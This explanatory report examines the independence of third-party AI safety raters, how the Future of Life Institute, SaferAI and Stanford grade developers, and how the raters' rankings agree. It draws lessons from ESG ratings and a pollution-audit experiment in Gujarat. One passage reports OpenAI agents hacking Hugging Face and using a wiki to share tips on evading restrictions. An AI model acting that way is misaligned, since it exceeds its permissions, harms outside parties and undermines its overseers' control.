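# The independence of AI safety raters, and whether they should weigh benefits as well as risks

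## What do third-party AI safety raters do, and what does independence mean for them?

Third-party AI safety raters are outside organisations that publish grades or scores for how well AI developers manage the dangers of their technology. Other outside assessors test AI models or examine a company's practices and report what they find without giving a grade. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known developers.

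Developers also test their own systems and describe the results in reports called system cards. Critics often object to relying on these tests alone. Rumman Chowdhury, speaking as chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence at a workshop held by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

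Developers also see some use in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outsiders can help confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods, and supply expertise. All of these suit a company that wants its claims checked, but independence matters most when the company would rather not have a finding published.

### Three kinds of assessor

Some raters work from public documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies manage risk, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored developers on a website called AI Lab Watch. These raters usually publish scorecards, which compare several developers on the same indicators. An indicator is a single item, such as a company's whistleblowing policy. Because the documents are public,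 the raters don't need developers' permission, and a developer can't respond to a low grade by cutting off access.

They also have access to less information. SaferAI can grade every line of a company's written policy on preventing model theft without learning whether the engineers follow it. Brundage and colleagues knew of only limited efforts to add non-public information to such grades, though they expect that the experts who score companies for the AI Safety Index draw partly on their own private knowledge.

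Evaluators need closer access to developers and their models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can do. Apollo Research looks for deception in models, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for inspecting how models behave. Any of them can learn something as an ordinary customer, but they need the developer's agreement to test a model before release or read internal documents. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to the end of 2025, report that most evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers. Test periods rarely lasted more than a few weeks and were often only days long, under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated case by case.

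Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In a few pilots, government institutes saw internal documentation and a model's intermediate reasoning, which most outsiders never see. The UK and US both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to the "trusted adoption of advanced AI".

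| Kind of assessor | Who pays | What it sees | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters using public documents (Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch) | Mostly donors | Company policies, system cards and other public material; occasionally more | Grades or scores that compare companies |
| Evaluators that need access (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | Donors; for some evaluators, developers too | Models, sometimes before release; sometimes internal documents | Reports on a model, a company's risk assessment or an incident, often on terms agreed with the developer |
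| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Taxpayers | Models before release, by voluntary agreement; deeper access in some pilots | Research, testing methods and some test results |

Funding arrangements vary more than the payment column shows. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, while Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators sometimes depend on the companies for money as well as access. Donors have sustained much of the field, but Tech Policy Press, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, described their support as unpredictable and too small for the demand.

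### Ratings, evaluations and audits

People use these words loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses one term, "third-party AI assessment", for all of them. That is sensible for a survey of policy proposals, but it hides differences in how much an outsider may conclude.

A rating is a grade or score. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means checking one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An audit demands more, because the auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. A company could therefore earn a good rating for a well-written promise, and do well in an evaluation of one model, without ever being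 audited.

Anthropic published a report assessing the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, and METR reviewed the report's method, test results and description of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI. The paper's definitions are clear and close to ordinary auditing usage. Its case for more auditing deserves a little more caution, since some of the co-authors' organisations would be candidates to carry out the audits.

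"Third party" also has a technical meaning. In a first-party assessment, a company checks itself. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in the product, typically a customer, checks the supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the company nor someone with an interest in the product. Some companies call their internal audit departments independent, but Brundage and colleagues reject that label because a department that is separate from the product teams is still part of the company.

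Rival developers are hard to classify as third-party raters. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models, and in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs do this routinely, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. A rival is outside the company and understands the technology, but it gains if its competitor looks bad. If two rivals each expect leniency in return, each may instead gain by going easy on the other.

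### Independence in fact and in appearance

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway an assessor's judgement, whether or not it does. An assessor is independent in fact if they are free of undue influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of all their ties would still regard them as free of it.

An assessor can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. An evaluator whose spouse works for a developer may report on it honestly, while another with no visible tie may slant a finding in the hope of a job. Financial auditors have long had to be independent in both senses, because nobody can inspect their motives, whereas a shareholding or a fee leaves a record. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, to help avoid "the appearance or the reality of conflict".

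The recent argument over METR has mostly been about whether it appears independent. Curi reported that critics had singled out METR staff for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, but did not report any claim that METR had got a finding wrong. The complaint still matters, because readers who distrust an assessor get little from its reports even when they are accurate.

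Independence can fail in at least five ways. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may soften a report to keep the client. Staff who once worked for the developer, or hope to, may judge it too leniently. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to examine its systems may withhold criticism to keep that access. A government that wants its own industry to win, or has quarrelled with one company, may influence what its institute tests and publishes. And people who founded an organisation to warn of AI's dangers may be too quick to see them.

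These pressures affect raters differently. Raters that use public documents avoid the problem of access and most of the problem of fees, but they are still subject to the influence of donors and of their own mission. Government institutes don't depend on fees, but they answer to ministers. The British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, and their network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has since done the same and refocused on the science of measurement. These changes show who sets the agenda, though they don't prove that anybody changed a test. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because they think spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

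Fees and access give an assessor reasons to be lenient, while a mission to warn of danger gives it reasons to be harsh. A reader therefore can't correct for bias by raising or lowering every grade by the same amount.

### What a safety grade leaves out

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions for millions of people, and a rater gives the company an A for safety. The rater has correctly found that the company guards its models against theft, tests whether they would help someone make weapons, and protects employees who report problems. The grade doesn't show whether the chatbot catches illnesses early or tells sick people to stay at home, so readers can't tell from it whether the product does more good than harm, or whether a competitor with a C does more good.

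The rater in this example has made no mistake. It has a risk-only mandate, which means it assesses dangers and safeguards but not the technology's benefits. The alternative is a balanced assessment, which reports both benefits and harms and explains how the assessor compared them.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would assess only risks. Auditors would examine four subjects: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would not measure benefits, although the paper cites benefits as a reason for having audits, because businesses and public agencies would adopt AI with more confidence if a trusted outsider had checked it.

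There is a reasonable argument for having raters assess only risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled people asking whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the odds were fixed, and called this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation" (Amodei, 2026). He holds that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and governments make. If so, a rater who grades safeguards is measuring the part that a company can change. The opposing worry is that risk-only ratings leave out lost benefits. When a developer holds back a useful medical model for three more months of testing, such a rating can record the extra caution but not the patients who waited.

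### The calls for outside evaluators in September 2026

For years a poor grade from a non-profit carried no formal penalty, and developers gave evaluators access when it suited them. This arrangement began to look inadequate in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes these events as the background to what Amodei did next.

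On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The outsiders, called embedded evaluators, would work at the company permanently. They would have as much access as the Anthropic staff who assess risks, and Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published.

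Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably within days, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

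More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. California's governor signed two laws, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). One concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI developers under a public framework. The other creates a registry of evaluators.

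This made independence more important, because small organisations that had been writing reports for specialists might now police an industry. It was also unclear who would choose among them. The White House preferred that the companies police themselves; "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official told Curi. Yet some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

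Supporters of outside evaluation also had doubts. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot flaws but can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix those flaws. Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's executive director, welcomed the companies' steps toward public transparency but told Curi that these rested only on "their goodwill".

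By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot programme OpenAI announced that month appeared much more restrictive.

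## How is a company's safety grade worked out, and do different raters agree?

Embedded evaluators have barely started work, so comparisons of developers still depend mostly on raters who read public documents. One of the broadest such ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute graded nine companies and gave none higher than a C+.

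### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute's staff began by choosing 37 indicators and sorting them into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (nine) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the policies in which companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks.
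- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (four) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and conduct toward regulation.

Staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, benchmark results, company policies and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

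The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to fill in a safety survey. But answering also helps a company's score directly, because the answers fill gaps in the public record and taking part is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. A company that doesn't answer because it distrusts the institute therefore loses some credit.

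Seven outside reviewers graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer received sheets of evidence, arranged by indicator, and gave each company one letter grade in each domain the reviewer knew well. The institute asked them to grade against an absolute standard rather than on a curve.

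The institute set no weights within a domain, so in Risk Assessment one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing before release and another to experiments on whether a model helps people do harm. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

That last step gives some indicators much more influence than others. The ten Information Sharing indicators together make up a sixth of the overall score, and so do the four Existential Safety indicators. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each Existential Safety indicator would count for 4.2% of the total and each Information Sharing indicator for 1.7%. Whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators, would count for an eighth of a company's grade. The real shares depend on the weights each reviewer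 had in mind, which nobody outside the panel knows.

### Working out Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six domain letters were C+ for Risk Assessment, B- for Current Harms, B- for Safety Frameworks, D+ for Existential Safety, B for Governance & Accountability and B+ for Information Sharing. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The letters therefore average out as follows:

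(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The institute reported an overall score of 2.66 for Anthropic, which is consistent with the company's letter grades. Each letter marks the bottom of a band, so a domain average of 2.69 still appears as a C+. Anthropic's letters alone allow an overall score anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Calculating the overall score from the letters gives too low a result for all nine companies, as one would expect if the institute always rounds down.

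| Company | Overall grade | Reported score | Average of the six domain letters | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | No |
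| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | No |

Rounding to letter grades makes some small changes look large. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave OpenAI a C+, with a score of 2.31. In the next edition, in July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary, so the table of grades shows a C (the accompanying text still has C+). xAI fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but the trend row marks both changes with the same downward arrow.

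One reviewer could have reversed OpenAI's drop. If five people graded a domain and one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its domain score would have risen by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, enough to restore the C+. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is even smaller, at 0.01, and Alibaba Cloud has the higher published letter grade. The institute reports scores to two decimal places, but differences in the second decimal place mean very little.

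Letter grades also hide disagreement among the reviewers. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July. Between the two editions, though, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers presumably gave more weight to the framework's detail, which the panel judged the best of the nine. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed on a B- or split between A and C.

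Some results are too large for these issues to change. Even considerable disagreement about individual marks would not close the gap of more than a grade point between Anthropic and Meta. Existential Safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest in it, with a D+ each, and six companies failed. No company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to pause.

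The institute acknowledges several limits to its method. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety or just discloses little. It couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely publish the figure. It treats benchmark results as a minimum estimate of harm, since benchmarks miss problems such as self-harm linked to chatbots. It also says that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

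### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI leaves less to each grader's discretion and grades much less of what a company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, not their system cards, research or other material. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. The team narrowed the scope because some companies publish far more than others, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped.

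The team wrote 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it never mentions a practice, 50% if it describes the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

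One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes such a post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar.

The criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them (its safeguards) and 49% for governance. Its average of 34% was the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI followed with 33%, then G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each had 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

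These percentages are very low, but the team deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. For a more forgiving comparison, it also took the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the same weights. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would get 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of these commitments in writing, so a rival can't easily call any one of them impossible, though a single company might not be able to meet them all at once.

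Two researchers did the first round of scoring, one for governance and one for the other three dimensions, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. A company that thinks a score is too low can find the passage SaferAI relied on and dispute the score. It can't do this with a letter grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel, although the institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw.

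This openness matters because SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati technology group, write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. G42 could have scored well without favouritism, because a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to meet more of them. But it is still a conflict of interest, and the published reasons are readers' main protection against it.

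SaferAI takes companies' frameworks at face value, even though xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. SaferAI can give credit for a commitment to hire outside auditors, but it can't tell whether the auditors will be any good. A careful company that writes little down may also score too low.

SaferAI's scores also go out of date quickly. The paper assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% score doesn't reflect the new version from February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

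### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Princeton, instead scores companies on how much they disclose. A company that published alarming test results would get the same point as one that published reassuring results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards. One of those 36 is whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits.

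IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41. Five large members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one.

Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. This is a good result, since two people answering yes or no at random, in roughly the proportions the team did, would agree a little over half the time. The indicators are clear enough for colleagues to apply them in the same way, though this agreement doesn't establish that they are the right indicators.

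The companies then had a chance to respond. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Many of these changes were surely right, because a company knows where it has published things, and one of the index's aims is to persuade companies to disclose more. Still, companies with staff to spare for the exchange have an advantage. Wan and colleagues themselves report that companies that prepare their own reports and engage more score considerably higher. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

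Klyman, one of the lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had settled all the scores by then, and another author reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The paper describes the latest fall as a reversal of progress, which is only partly justified. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the team also rewrote the index between those two editions and deliberately made several indicators stricter. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and nine were unchanged. Nobody can tell from the averages how much of the 17-point drop came from companies' conduct and how much from harder indicators.

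### The objections to the first edition

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron criticized the first edition in detail the month it appeared, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), published on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source research group. They mainly objected that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Lambert (2023), introducing the critique in a newsletter, instead defined transparency as "openness in good faith".

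Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model built openly by a large research collaboration. It lost points for lacking things that only make sense for a paid service, such as a way for users to appeal enforcement decisions. It also lost points for supposedly not disclosing information that was in its published paper. The critics calculated that it deserved 85%, far above the 54% that the first edition's top scorer received. They weren't disinterested, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which they disclosed. But their specific corrections are easy to check.

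They also worried that, under any scorecard, a company could hire people to write a document for each indicator without changing anything it does. They compared this to a gun manufacturer handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which might be good practice but wouldn't make the company more transparent. Small research groups, unlike large companies, can't afford such paperwork.

The critics also objected that the index counted some topics several times by splitting them into separate questions, and that the team hadn't published how much scores changed after companies complained. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, the team's summary of the first edition, reported that all ten developers responded and eight contested their scores.

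In private messages that the critics quoted, the index's creators replied to some of this. They said a developer would get the points on user data if it stated that it doesn't store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later accuse them of. The creators also pointed to six indicators on which a developer earns points for releasing its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The critics found that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points.

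Later editions dealt with several of the objections, though Wan and colleagues attribute the changes to their own experience and to talks with companies. These editions report how much scores change after companies respond, and they leave out developers that aren't companies. A developer that rents its computers can earn the energy point by naming the supplier that holds the figures. To get credit for a reproducible test, a company must publish the code and prompts, which are harder to fake than a written description. The worry about rewarding paperwork remains, because the raters still judge companies by their documents.

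### How closely the rankings match

If raters using different methods put companies in much the same order, readers might reasonably trust that order more. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI used its 65 criteria. The institute's grades come from its July *AI Safety Index* (2025). The table shows each company's rank among the five in brackets.

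| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | SaferAI's later paper | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Stanford's index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1) | 2.64 (1) | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.10 (2) | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 1.76 (3) | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | (2) |
| Meta | 22% (3) | 1.06 (5) | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | (4) |
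| xAI | 18% (5) | 1.23 (4) | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two orderings match. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when there is no relation between them, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For July 2025 the differences are 0 for Anthropic, 0 for OpenAI, 1 for Google DeepMind, 2 for Meta and 1 for xAI, and the squares add up to 6. With five companies the formula gives:

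1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (25 − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.70

The later pair of ratings gives the same figure because neither rater's ranking changed. Stanford's ranking has a correlation of 0.70 with SaferAI's and 0.80 with the institute's December grades.

A correlation of 0.70 across only five companies is weak evidence that the raters agree. The companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those match a given ranking at least this well, so two raters ranking at random would do as well about 12% of the time. A single change of place also moves the figure a lot. In the summer of 2026 Meta overtook xAI in the institute's index, and that alone raises the correlation with SaferAI's paper from 0.70 to 0.90.

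The raters also share materials. SaferAI gave the institute its four Safety Frameworks indicators and the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The Future of Life Institute's table *Risk Governance* (July 2025) scores companies on numbered criteria that closely resemble SaferAI's. It gives Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer and the other four companies 0%, which matches SaferAI's paper. The institute's own panel decides the final grades, but because the panel starts from SaferAI's questions and evidence, it is likely to repeat some of SaferAI's mistakes.

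The institute also borrows AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for its Existential Safety domain, and two benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the transparency index, for Current Harms. Agreement among these raters is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Even without borrowing, they would still rely mostly on the same company documents, so a misleading published policy could mislead all of them.

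The rankings support fairly modest conclusions. All three raters put Anthropic first of the five companies, OpenAI in the top three and xAI in the bottom two, but they disagree on whether Meta is better or worse than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while their own paper puts Meta one point ahead.

### Where the disagreements come from

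Investors have had a similar problem for years with ratings of companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The same company can do well with one agency and badly with another. MIT Sloan, summarising an early version of research by three of its scholars, reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies. Credit ratings from different agencies agree much more closely.

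Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon examined six agencies in the published version of *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). They sorted the agencies' hundreds of indicators into common categories so they could divide the disagreement into three parts. Scope is disagreement over what to include, as when one agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out. Measurement is disagreement over how a company is doing on the same thing, as when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weight is disagreement over how much each thing matters. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

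All three kinds of disagreement occur in AI ratings. Differences in scope explain most of the July 2025 dispute over Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies a D+ for their safety frameworks, the only area that SaferAI also graded. xAI scored higher overall because it did better on information sharing (C+ against Meta's D) and governance (C- against D-), and much of what the institute grades in those two areas lies outside a safety framework.

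In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, but SaferAI, whose indicators the panel was using, put Meta slightly ahead. Differences in scope can't explain much of this disagreement, since both raters judged the same policies under the same four headings. SaferAI marked DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and gave Meta credit for describing specific ways a catastrophe could happen. The panel may have been more forgiving of vague wording, which would be a difference in measurement, or may have cared more about DeepMind's safeguards, which would be a difference in weight.

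A different weighting could have reversed SaferAI's ranking of Meta and DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance. DeepMind got 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%. SaferAI counts the four equally, which puts Meta ahead. With the same scores, but with treatment counting for 40% and the others for 20% each, DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. The rank correlation with the institute's July 2025 grades would then rise from 0.70 to 0.90.

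This suggests that weights may explain more of the disagreement between raters of AI developers than the 6% found for ESG ratings, at least where two companies are nearly level. Scope probably matters more too, because some AI raters cover a single type of document, while ESG agencies all try to cover a whole company. Nobody has yet done the calculation properly for AI. It would need every rater's score on every indicator. SaferAI and the Stanford team publish theirs, but the institute's reviewers grade whole domains, so its index has no indicator scores.

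Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores in particular categories. An analyst who admires a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on both labour practices and pollution. AI safety raters are at obvious risk of this. The institute's reviewers know which company they are grading, and several have strong public views about the industry. Anthropic led five of the institute's six domains in July 2026. That could be because it really was better in nearly every area, or because reviewers had a generally good opinion of it. The institute could find out which by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously and checking whether those who were generous to a company in one domain were also generous to it in the others.

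Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed making every ESG rater use the same method, arguing that a single standard would fix an imperfect measure in place and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They also found that the ratings, though noisy, contain useful information, particularly about stock returns. Investors can test an ESG rating against returns every year, but AI safety raters have no comparable outcome to check their grades against, because the catastrophes they worry about most haven't happened.

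## What happens in other industries when the inspected firm pays the inspector?

Nobody can yet check AI safety grades against the catastrophes they are meant to warn of, so the best evidence on whether payment sways an assessor comes from older industries. In many of these, the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector, as factories do for pollution audits, bond issuers for credit ratings and listed companies for audits of their annual accounts. Researchers have compared these inspectors' reports with pollution readings, later defaults and the judgements of people working for the opposing party.

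### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence is a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Under the ordinary system, which dates from a 1996 court order, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant.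 At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
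- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants still under the old system. For suspended particulate matter (tiny particles and droplets in boiler smoke), auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Auditors seem to have reported numbers that would attract no attention.

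The table covers all the pollutants, with approximate percentages worked out from the paper's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, while the engineers found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

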